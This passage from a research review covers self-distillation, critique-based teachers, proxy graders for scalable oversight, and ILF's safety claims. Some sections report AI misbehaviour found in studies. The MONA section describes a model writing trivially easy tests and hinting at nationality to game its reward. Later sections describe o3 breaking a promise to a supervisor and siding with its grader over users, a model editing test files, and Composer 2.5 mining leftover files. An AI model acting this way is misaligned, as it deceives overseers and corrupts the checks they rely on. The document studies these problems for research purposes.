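Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on each of the five subjects and tested it on all of them. On the training subject, SDPO learned faster at first but finished about level with GRPO, averaging 66.1% against 67.0%. Training on any one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, whereas training with GRPO raised it by about one point. After training on tool use, however, SDPO slightly raised accuracy on the other subjects and GRPO slightly lowered it.

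The original study had reported little forgetting, but it measured this after training on code. Average accuracy on benchmarks unrelated to the training fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO. Whether SDPO harms a model's other abilities evidently depends on the training data.

### Mathematics: the teacher's thinking mode

In mathematics, the dispute is mainly about whether the reference solution contributes anything in OPSD. Qwen3 models can either write out long reasoning before they answer ("thinking on") or answer more directly ("thinking off"). The original OPSD experiments used a teacher with thinking on and a student with thinking off, so the teacher had two advantages, the solution and the thinking mode.

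Adhinarta and colleagues varied them separately. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with thinking off. It scored 19.3% before training.

| In the teacher's prompt | Teacher thinking on | Teacher thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| The solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

All the improvement came from the teacher's thinking mode. Including the correct solution helped no more than including an irrelevant one, and including no solution gave the best result. Trained students learned to reason at length even with thinking mode off, and often wrote the marker that closes a block of reasoning.

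Qiu and Agarwal independently found the same pattern. When teachers had thinking turned on and students had it turned off, removing the solution raised accuracy by 15.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 8.6 for Qwen3-8B. Adhinarta and colleagues found instead that removing the solution lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 45.8% to 34.4%. But an irrelevant solution gave 46.1%, so the correct solution's content made no difference there either.

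This explanation doesn't apply to SDPO's coding results, because Hübotter and colleagues disabled thinking for both the teacher and the student. The objection to the coding results is that the gains are confined to the training problems, while the objection to the mathematics results is that the gains are real but have another cause.

### Suppressed search in thinking models

OPSD can make models worse when they train with thinking on. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested five models trained this way on competition mathematics, and all five lost accuracy. To find the cause, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with different teachers.

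| Teacher | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the correct solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the correct solution | 30.8% |

Training with a larger teacher helped, but showing that same teacher the solution turned the gain into a loss, so the harm came from the privileged information and not from on-policy distillation itself. Qwen3-4B's accuracy held steady when the researchers turned thinking off for training and back on for testing, which is consistent with the small gains Adhinarta and colleagues saw with the same setup.

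The damage appeared mainly when models were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models matched or beat the originals, but at 32,000 to 38,000 they only matched them or did worse. A teacher that has been given the answer assigns lower probability to words such as "wait" or "maybe", which often begin a check or a change of approach, and the student learns to use them less. Kaur and colleagues counted the positions where no next token had a probability above 25%, a sign that several lines of reasoning were still open. When the teacher was given a full solution, the typical share of such positions fell from 8.3% to 3.5%. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm.

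### Leaked information and collapse

The formula for SDPO's advantage helps explain these failures. The advantage is the log of the ratio between a token's probability with some extra text in the context and its probability without that text, which is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the text. It measures how strongly the text predicts the token, not how much the token contributes to a correct answer. If the teacher's context includes a correct program whose loop variable is named `x`, the token `x` gets a positive advantage along with the logic.

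Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, describe the result as leakage of privileged information. When the teacher's next token depends on text the student can't see, the student can never match the teacher by reasoning from the task alone. It can instead associate each training task with features of that task's solution, which improves training scores for a while but doesn't help on new tasks. This explanation fits SDPO's results on LiveCodeBench, though Li and colleagues tested it on science questions.

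Collapse is a broader problem, in which a model keeps narrowing the range of solutions it can produce. Robert and Qader cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B in which self-distillation raised pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also cause collapse, but self-distillation adds another cause when the teacher sees one of the model's successful answers. That answer is most likely to follow the approach the model already uses most often, and training then makes the model use it even more.

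### Proposed repairs

Some repairs reduce the teacher's influence where it seems to depend too heavily on what it has seen. DemoPSD trains the student towards a compromise between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{target}} \propto \pi_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\alpha_t}\;\pi_{\text{student}}^{\,\alpha_t}$$

The weight α rises as the student and teacher disagree more at a given token, up to a fixed maximum. In the earlier example, the student gave the dot a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.1. With α at 0.5, the target would be about 0.29. Moving the target toward the student limits leakage but also weakens the correction, since the two should also disagree where the student has made a mistake. On science questions, the method beat both SDPO and GRPO by up to 4.2% and kept the model's outputs more varied.

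Purified OPSD instead compares the teacher's probabilities with those of the original model and discounts changes that come only from seeing the solution. Qiu and Agarwal tested it on mathematics with thinking on, where it finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original models, while standard OPSD finished 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. So a student can learn something from a solution if the training target filters it. In their coding test with Qwen3-4B, Purified OPSD finished 4.5 points above standard OPSD on LiveCodeBench and 6.6 points above on new CodeContests problems.

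Neither repair addresses a more basic weakness, that a teacher may not know where the student went wrong. Qiu and Agarwal gave teachers the solutions to mathematics problems that the teachers had previously failed, and the teachers' accuracy rose from at most 3% to between 41% and 64%. But when the same teachers judged partial solutions that contained an error, they identified only 13% to 26% as wrong.

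### Teachers that read a critique first

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, argue that finding a mistake takes reasoning, because it requires comparing the attempt with the solution step by step, and that a model that only assigns probabilities to existing text never does this. They propose having a model first write a critique that quotes each faulty sentence and explains the fault, then giving the teacher that critique in place of the solution.

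To test the idea, they collected wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems and had other models mark the first error in each. They then measured how much the teacher's probabilities shifted just after the error compared with error-free passages in the same answer, in units of the standard deviation across those passages. A useful teacher's probabilities should shift more at errors (a positive number), and it should lower the probability of what the student wrote there (a negative number). The table shows the ranges over three sets of problems for Qwen3-1.7B.

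| In the teacher's prompt | Shift at the error | Change in the student's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | −0.17 to 0.14 | −0.14 to 0.17 |
| A critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | 0.16 to 0.25 | −0.14 to −0.07 |
| A critique by GPT-5.2 | 0.75 to 0.99 | −0.90 to −0.54 |

Given the reference solution, the teacher reacted hardly more to errors than to sound reasoning. Given GPT-5.2's critiques, it reacted clearly to errors and in the right direction, and it gave more weight to words that begin a correction, such as "Wait", which OPSD tends to suppress. GPT-5.2 saw the same reference solution as the teacher but is far more capable. It found an error within five sentences of a marked one in 57% to 67% of the wrong answers, compared with 18% to 21% for the small model. Self-written critiques helped more in Olmo-3-32B-Think, with shifts of 0.40 to 0.54, so larger models may not need critiques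 from another model.

These measurements concern the training signal, and improving the signal doesn't guarantee that the student will perform better. Robert and Qader report a mathematics experiment by Kara and Ersoy that trained students on such a signal. The critic copied the correct steps of an answer word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones in the student's style. Students whose teacher was given this text scored 5.3 points higher than those whose teacher was given the reference solution, and 16.1 points higher than those trained with GRPO. A rewritten step is partly a demonstration, though, so the gain can't be attributed to criticism alone. The SDPO experiments on code used error reports and correct programs, so they don't show whether a written critique of the program would have helped the model with new problems.

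### Hints at the faulty step in Composer 2.5

A coding agent can take hundreds of steps before it receives a reward, so locating its mistakes is especially important. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, dealt with this in the model it released in May 2026. Suppose the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets a "Tool not found" message and goes on to finish the job. That one mistake among hundreds of valid calls has almost no effect on the final reward.

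Cursor's method inserts a short hint, such as a reminder listing the available tools, into the text just before the faulty step. The model's probabilities with the hint serve as the teacher. In this example, they give less weight to the unavailable tool and more to a valid one. A KL loss then moves the student towards those probabilities for that step only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole task. Cursor used this method for habits such as coding style and how the model communicates with users.

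This design avoids some of the problems found in the research. The training system locates the mistake, so the teacher doesn't have to search for it, and a list of tools reveals little about the task's solution. The continuing reward also keeps the agent working toward finishing the task.

Cursor reports no separate gain for the hints, so it is unknown how much they improved the model. Composer 2.5 also trained on harder tasks and on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and any of these changes could account for its better results.

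## Training with few expert comments where no test exists

Judging whether a short story is good or a research plan is worth following takes an expert, because neither has an equivalent of the unit tests that check whether a program works. Reinforcement learning can require such judgements on 100,000 outputs or more.

This is part of the scalable oversight problem, the question of how people can supervise models that may become more capable than they are. Much of the research concerns outputs too difficult for anyone to judge. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study an easier case, in which experts can judge the outputs but don't have time to read most of them. In their method, the expert comments on a small sample. A proxy reward model, which stands in for the expert, learns from those comments and scores everything else.

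### Over-optimizing a grader

Training against a proxy usually works at first, because the proxy penalizes many of the same faults as the expert. Later, the policy learns to produce outputs that the proxy overrates. The proxy's scores keep rising while the expert's scores fall, which researchers call over-optimization. When Ye and Benton trained against a proxy that had learned nothing from the expert, this happened within a few hundred steps.

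They estimate the effect of a small training step on the expert's average score as

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\, A_{\text{pr}}(x,y)\right]$$

*R* is the expert's score for an output, *A* is the advantage the proxy assigns to it, and η is the step size. Suppose the expert would score four stories 70, 60, 50 and 40, and the proxy assigns an advantage of 1 to the first two and −1 to the others. The average of *RA* is (70 + 60 − 50 − 40)/4 = 10, so the step should raise the expert's average score. If the proxy instead assigns 1 to the second and fourth stories and −1 to the others, the average of *RA* is −5 and the step should lower the expert's average score.

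Agreement between the proxy and the expert fell as training went on. The formula also usually predicted an improvement even when the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that this is because some faults, such as incoherence or excessive length, can make quality collapse suddenly. Developers therefore can't rely on the formula to decide when to stop, and still need to consult the expert during training.

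### Training, checking and asking again

The method repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy against the proxy with reinforcement learning.
2. Stop when the expert's scores for the policy's outputs start to fall.
3. Collect new written feedback from the expert on the policy's current outputs.
4. Use the feedback to update the proxy, then continue training.

Ye and Benton tested it on two tasks, with a stronger model in place of the human expert. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words on a given topic, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert critiqued each output in detail, then scored it out of 100. The proxy started as a copy of the model in training.

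To find out how much improvement was possible, the researchers also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured each cheaper method by its performance gap recovered, the share of that improvement it achieved:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score with the cheaper method} - \text{score before training}}{\text{score with direct expert training} - \text{score before training}}$$

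A method that raised the story score by 19.5 points would recover 50% of the gap.

### Prompting the proxy or fine-tuning it

One way to update the proxy is to change its prompt. The expert model read ten outputs along with its own assessments and the proxy's, then wrote a rubric of what the proxy should look for. Since some rubrics worked much better than others, the researchers generated 10 or 20 at a time and used the three that produced the closest agreement with the expert. They checked for over-optimization every 50 training steps, using about 100 new expert assessments each time.

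Most of the expert's work went into choosing rubrics and checking progress. In the story task, each rubric used ten assessments, but comparing the rubrics took 800. Choosing outputs on which the proxy was uncertain or disagreed with the expert worked no better than choosing them at random.

The other way is to fine-tune the proxy to reproduce the expert's assessments, including the written critique. This needs more data, because training on a small number of assessments at first made the story proxy agree less with the expert. The smallest version for the story task used 3,000 initial assessments and 1,500 more for each update, while the largest used 20,000 and 10,000. The fine-tuned proxies were harder to over-optimize against, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

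The table shows the share of the gap recovered and the saving in expert assessments compared with direct training.

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on smaller samples | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
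| Fine-tuning on larger samples | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped with stories, though nearly all of the gain came from the first rubric. On research plans, the original proxy did slightly better without them. Haiku may already have judged plans much as Opus did, since both models come from Anthropic. A human expert's opinions might be harder for Haiku to predict.

Fine-tuning worked well on both tasks. Ye and Benton tested whether the later rounds of feedback mattered by restarting the story training from the original policy, using proxies from different rounds. Proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the original policy's stories, did not. Fresh feedback helped here, whereas repeated rounds of ILF had brought no clear benefit in the summarization study.

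The researchers ran each method only once or twice, and results varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random seed. They also stopped the direct training by hand when its outputs became too repetitive, so the size of the gap depends partly on their judgement.

### How much the written comments added

To test what the expert's written comments added, Ye and Benton trained another story proxy on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as the largest fine-tuned version. After each update, the proxy agreed with the expert again, but the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps. The proxy trained on the same amount of data with full assessments recovered the whole gap.

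However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the comments, because the score-only proxy produced a number directly while the other wrote a critique before scoring. Writing out its reasoning might have made the critique-writing proxy more reliable even without the expert's comments to learn from.

Another version used comments without scores. The proxy read the expert's comment on a story and wrote its own assessment, then learned to produce that assessment without the comment. This is self-distillation applied to the grader. It recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as a version that was also given the scores. Experts might only need to say what is good and bad about a story, without scoring it.

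### Reward models trained on human critiques

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test, using critiques written by people. They trained reward models to read two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. Both versions in their main comparison wrote critiques, but only one earned a reward for matching the human critique.

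A model rewarded only for picking the better of two answers can easily earn the reward with bad reasoning. In one example, a model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, called both factually correct, and chose the right one for its structure. The human reviewer had rejected the other answer for its historical errors. The researchers estimate that 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even from leading models.

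Their method gives a reward of 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right choice, and a bonus if the main points of the critique also match the human's. GPT-5-mini compares the two by counting how many of the human's points the critique includes and how many of the critique's points the human also made. Using only the first count encouraged reward hacking, presumably because a critique could score well by listing every possible fault.

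Giving the grader a human critique for comparison makes it much more accurate. On 49 examples that the researchers had labelled, GPT-5-mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49% of the time without the human critique and 86% of the time with it.

Only one of the training datasets included human critiques. For the rest, a second model learned to predict the bonus. The researchers had to keep updating this model as the critiques changed, because a fixed version became less accurate during training. Ye and Benton's proxy needed fresh feedback for the same reason.

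Adding a bonus for matching human critiques improved a 7-billion-parameter reward model on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports an average accuracy of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, a gain of 3.2 points. However, the seven scores it lists for the model with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points.

The difference was larger when the reward models chose among programs. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 77.1% of the tasks in HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. The rate fell to 75.0% when the reward model trained without human critiques chose one of eight programs, but rose to 86.0% when the reward model trained on human critiques did the choosing. The researchers also used each reward model to train a policy. Judges preferred the answers of the policy trained with the critique-based reward model in 52% of comparisons and the other policy's in 39%,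 though all the judges were language models.

### What 100,000 comments would cost

In 2023, Chen and colleagues paid about $23 for each annotated program, and annotating one took 27 minutes on average. At those rates, 100,000 annotated programs would cost about $2.3 million and take 45,000 hours.

| Saving in expert samples | Cost | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,300,000 | 45,000 |
| 3 times fewer | $767,000 | 15,000 |
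| 10 times fewer | $230,000 | 4,500 |
| 50 times fewer | $46,000 | 900 |

A tenfold reduction in hours makes the work feasible for many organisations, but the remaining 4,500 hours are still more than two years of full-time work for one person. A small team could manage the work after a fiftyfold reduction, but in the story task that reduction came with only about a third of the improvement.

These figures are rough. The $23 also paid for repairing the program, so a comment alone might cost less. But the programs were short and beginner-level, and an experienced alignment researcher's time would cost more than the annotators' did. There may also be too few such researchers to supply thousands of hours at any price.

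### Corrections that users make anyway

Users of a deployed product often correct a model's output for their own purposes, at no extra cost to the developer. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such corrections to train a code-completion model at the Chinese technology company Tencent. More than 10,000 people used the tool each day, and each made an average of 273 requests.

For every request, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It then records what the user leaves between them, whether by accepting the suggestion, editing it or writing something else. When the user moves on, a language model trims that code to the amount that would have made a useful suggestion. The researchers filter out errors and sensitive data, then fine-tune the completion model to produce the trimmed code from the original context.

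This resembles the last step of ILF, but the user supplies the refinement without writing a comment. The researchers used 50,000 samples for most of their experiments. Annotating that many would have cost $1.15 million at the 2023 price.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it was 25.0% with the earlier model and 37.6% with the new one. But a model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer or safer suggestions, and the training included examples of when to suggest nothing. The share of users' code that came from the model is harder to raise this way, and it rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.1% to 40.6% outside it.

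A user's final code isn't always the best answer either. Dong and colleagues note that it may be a quick workaround and that their method relies on users needing a result that works. They leave creative and subjective tasks to future work. A researcher who receives a weak experiment plan may discard it, and even a revised plan may turn out to be bad months later.

### Whether a model can replace the expert

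Ye and Benton used models as experts to make their experiments affordable. If models could judge research as well as people do, developers could use them in real training too, and the shortage of human comments would matter much less.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals, and ten experienced researchers scored them. Each model tested had to predict which proposal in a pair a researcher preferred. The study estimated that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference about 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 got 60% right, and none of the other 18 models did clearly better than chance.

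Those 18 included Opus 4.5, the expert in Ye and Benton's research task. Haiku's full recovery of the gap therefore shows that it learned to write plans that Opus rates highly, but human researchers might not agree with those ratings. The tasks differ, though, because Opus graded plans for a given proposal instead of comparing proposals. The result still supports the method for learning one judge's preferences from fewer samples, whether or not that judge is good.

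Before any discussion, researchers agreed on only 53% of preferences, about what guessing would give. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. After this, agreement reached 68% among the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The benchmark also requires a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, so it covers only the clearer cases.

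Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A written comment can show which of these caused a low score, and a developer could discard a comment based on a misreading. But a proxy trained on many experts' comments would still learn from people who disagree.

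Some of the models' errors may be fixable. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score also rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement pointed out that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models had no web search, so both might do better with more resources. But strong general ability doesn't guarantee good judgement of research. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

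*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in models' own research proposals. Six models wrote proposals using only the literature available in 2025, and the researchers compared these proposals with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. The comparison measures resemblance to human research, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count against a model.

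Models do much better when experiments give measurable results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave them fixed AI research problems and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding model ran. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computation. In another 2026 study, AI agents at Anthropic found ways to reduce alignment failures, such as deception, that worked better than experienced researchers' ideas. In both studies, the model could see how well one attempt had worked before choosing the next, which it can't do when it judges a proposal on paper.

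## Safety benefits and added capability

ILF's developers presented it partly as safety research. Chen and colleagues call it a weak version of scalable oversight because people improve the model by evaluating its outputs, without having to write better ones. The post *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* makes a fuller case for preferring ILF to RLHF. It argues that comments leave less room for misunderstanding than comparisons, that they can guide a model's process as well as its results, and that supervised fine-tuning may prove safer than reinforcement learning. The ILF experiments measured only the quality of summaries and programs, so evidence on these claims has to come from other studies.

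### What comments make clearer

A comparison shows which output people preferred but not why. In the post's example, an agent runs to the right and reaches its goal, and people approve. The agent can't tell whether they liked the direction or the destination, but they could explain which in a comment.

In reply to a reader, the researchers acknowledged that the work they had cited on this point was about goal misgeneralization, in which the training signal is correct but the model learns a different goal that fits it equally well. A clearer statement of what people want makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

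In ILF, however, the final model is not trained on the comments. In the example of adding the three lowest positive numbers, it is trained only on a program with an extra line. It could learn to pay attention to the word "positive", or just to filter lists before sorting them. Only the refinement model is given the comment that resolves this ambiguity, so the final model has to infer the reason for the extra line from examples. Critique fine-tuning and RLTF's feedback modelling train on the text of the comments, but their experiments measured accuracy, not whether models had learned the intended goal.

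### Whether ILF is process-based

Developers can supervise a model by judging only its final result (outcome-based supervision) or each step towards it (process-based supervision). The post calls ILF process-based because comments shape the target for each training update. Chen and colleagues also call ILF's signal process-based, and add that such signals reduce reward hacking (getting a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend) and improve reasoning. They cite *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022).

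In that study, a 70-billion-parameter model learned to solve grade-school math problems. Some versions were trained to imitate human-written solutions, which is process-based because the solutions show every step. Others were trained to imitate the model's own solutions whenever the final answer was right. Each version generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model trained on final answers selected one. People then checked the reasoning behind correct answers.

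| Training | How the answer was picked | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with the right answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with the right answer | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Process-based and outcome-based training led to similar accuracy, but the process-based models reasoned better. One outcome-trained model stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks every two days. However, the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

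These results support what Chen and colleagues say about reasoning, but the study didn't test their claims about reward hacking. Uesato and colleagues expect process-based feedback to remove the incentive to tamper with the reward, but they list this among motivations that nobody had yet validated empirically.

By their definitions, ILF for code is mostly outcome-based. They class sampling solutions, keeping those with the right final answer and fine-tuning on them as outcome-based. ILF for code does the same, using unit tests as the check. Repairs that passed went into the pool of possible training examples and the rest were thrown out, whether or not they followed the comment. People influenced the refinement model's repairs through their comments and the 44 human repairs it trained on, but they commented on finished programs, not on the steps of writing them. ILF for summaries gives the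 comments more weight because it selects refinements by whether they incorporate the feedback, though it too judges a finished text.

The difference may matter little in mathematics, where faulty steps rarely lead to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human judgements of individual steps 85% of the time, while the labels it had trained on agreed with them 77% of the time. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar effect, but it depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at judging final answers, then worse at judging steps. Uesato and colleagues expect outcomes to be a poorer guide in other areas. For example, manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction.

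*VeriGate* (2026) notes that learned models that judge each step can be biased and open to reward hacking, whereas a check on the outcome is hard to exploit if the checker is trustworthy. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also rates outcome-based rewards as more resistant to hacking, because a model can score well with a step-by-step grader by producing long but empty reasoning. For code, this resistance depends heavily on how good the tests are.

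### Feedback on steps when later rewards still count

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback on each step prevents reward hacking in programming, using tasks adapted from MBPP. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten test cases for a task, then a program. It earned one reward for tests that were valid and correct, and another for a program that passed them.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output. This made it easy to get a high reward in the second step, but the model's programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Feedback on the first step didn't prevent this, because easy tests still raised the reward in the second step.

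The researchers then used the same rewards but trained each step separately, so the model wasn't rewarded for making its later work easier. The model earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on the held-back tests. The method can't stop hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that just returns the expected outputs. It may also prevent a model from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems.

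In another of their experiments, a model summarized loan applications and then decided whether to approve them, without being allowed to consider nationality. When the reward for a summary depended on the decision it led to, the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. Avoiding this requires judging each step by whether it looks sensible, not by what happens afterwards. A person's comment can meet that condition, but ILF's unit-test filter doesn't. The filter's failure to meet it did little harm in the 2023 experiment, where each task was to write one short program, but would matter more for an agent whose early steps can affect how its later work is tested.

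### Supervised fine-tuning and reward-seeking

The post says ILF could be a viable alternative to RLHF if supervised fine-tuning is safer than reinforcement learning, but it doesn't claim that supervised fine-tuning is safer. It also describes a risk of the supervised approach, which is that ILF's refinements are AI-written, and a model that learns to predict AI-written text might predict what a malicious AI would write. The researchers suggest asking for refinements that look as human as possible.

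Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that it is "probably false" that RLHF is less safe than imitation when the resulting models are equally useful. He was uncertain, though, and said the question needed experiments.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides some relevant evidence. Scheurer also helped develop ILF. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model looks the same as one that shares their aims. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

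They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader favours a certain coding style, such as double quotes, and users favour the alternative. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. Neither set describes how AI models behave. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here *p* is the share of programs written in a given style when the documents say the grader prefers it, and *q* is the share when they say the other party does. Each term is the log-odds of a share, a scale that keeps changes near 0% or 100% from looking too small. A positive gap means the model uses a style more often when the grader is said to prefer it than when the other party is.

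The researchers measured this at four points during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, in a run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The gaps between pairs of parties that didn't include the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and uncertain on the other two.

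A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Point in o3's training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the log-odds scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The later model was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty was to its advantage, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look safer.

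Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking. They examined a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with unit tests as the only reward. This version had learned to edit the test files. On one measure of coding style, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

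This fits the 2023 researchers' worry about reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that ILF would do better. The trend comes from a single training run, and the study doesn't compare that run with an equally capable model trained by supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to do what its grader rewards. To check their measure, Højmark and colleagues trained such a model by generating transcripts, keeping those in which the model did what the grader would reward, and fine-tuning on them. They think this probably taught the model only a shallow pattern. Still, a model that imitates filtered examples can pick up whatever behaviour the filter selects for, and ILF for code also uses a filter.

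### Combining feedback with reinforcement learning

Most of the 2026 methods lack the possible advantage of avoiding reinforcement learning. RLTF and MulFeRL add written feedback to it, and SDPO's update is mathematically a form of it. These methods may keep the other advantages, depending on how they use the feedback. The hints in Composer 2.5's training are closer to process-based supervision than ILF's feedback is, since each hint concerns a single step. But the model also trained on a reward for the whole task, so the incentive to exploit the tests remains.

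Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 found workarounds on synthetic tasks rewarded by tests. Some tasks required the model to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program, and it sometimes recovered the missing information from leftover files. Cursor noticed this through automated monitoring. The company used textual feedback for many kinds of behaviour but doesn't say that it aimed any at these workarounds, so the episode doesn't show whether feedback can prevent them.

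Some uses of feedback might even encourage reward-seeking. Feedback modelling trains a model to predict what its critic will say, which requires some understanding of what the critic looks for. Reward-seeking depends on knowing a grader's preferences, though a model can know them without putting them before the user's. A study could apply Højmark and colleagues' measure to models trained with and without feedback modelling.

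### The dual-use objection

A reader of the 2023 post thought the algorithm would be helpful but objected to demonstrating it on programming. The reader wrote that a paper about accurate code generation "seems to push the dangerous side of a dual-use capability ...".

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes a general argument for this view. It uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that are a side effect of safety work. More capable models may avoid some accidents but can also do more harm, so the overall effect on safety is unclear. One of the paper's examples is training on people's preferences about tasks such as summarization and code generation, the two tasks used to test ILF. People prefer competent answers, so training a model to satisfy their preferences tends to make it more competent.

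In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one number per model, using the direction along which the models differed most. They then ranked the models by this number and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, two benchmarks of how well models satisfy human preferences. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure the preference benchmarks were hardly distinct from tests of ability.

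ILF's summarization results are also preference judgements and its code results are pass rates, and neither shows a safety gain separate from a gain in ability. A correlation across models doesn't prove that a particular method has no safety benefit, but it puts the burden of proof on those who claim one.

One commenter on Christiano's post made an economic version of the objection, attributing most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimating that the product did as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that RLHF had made only a modest difference, and that supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. If he is right, choosing a supervised method such as ILF wouldn't avoid the problem, since it could make models just as attractive to customers and investors.

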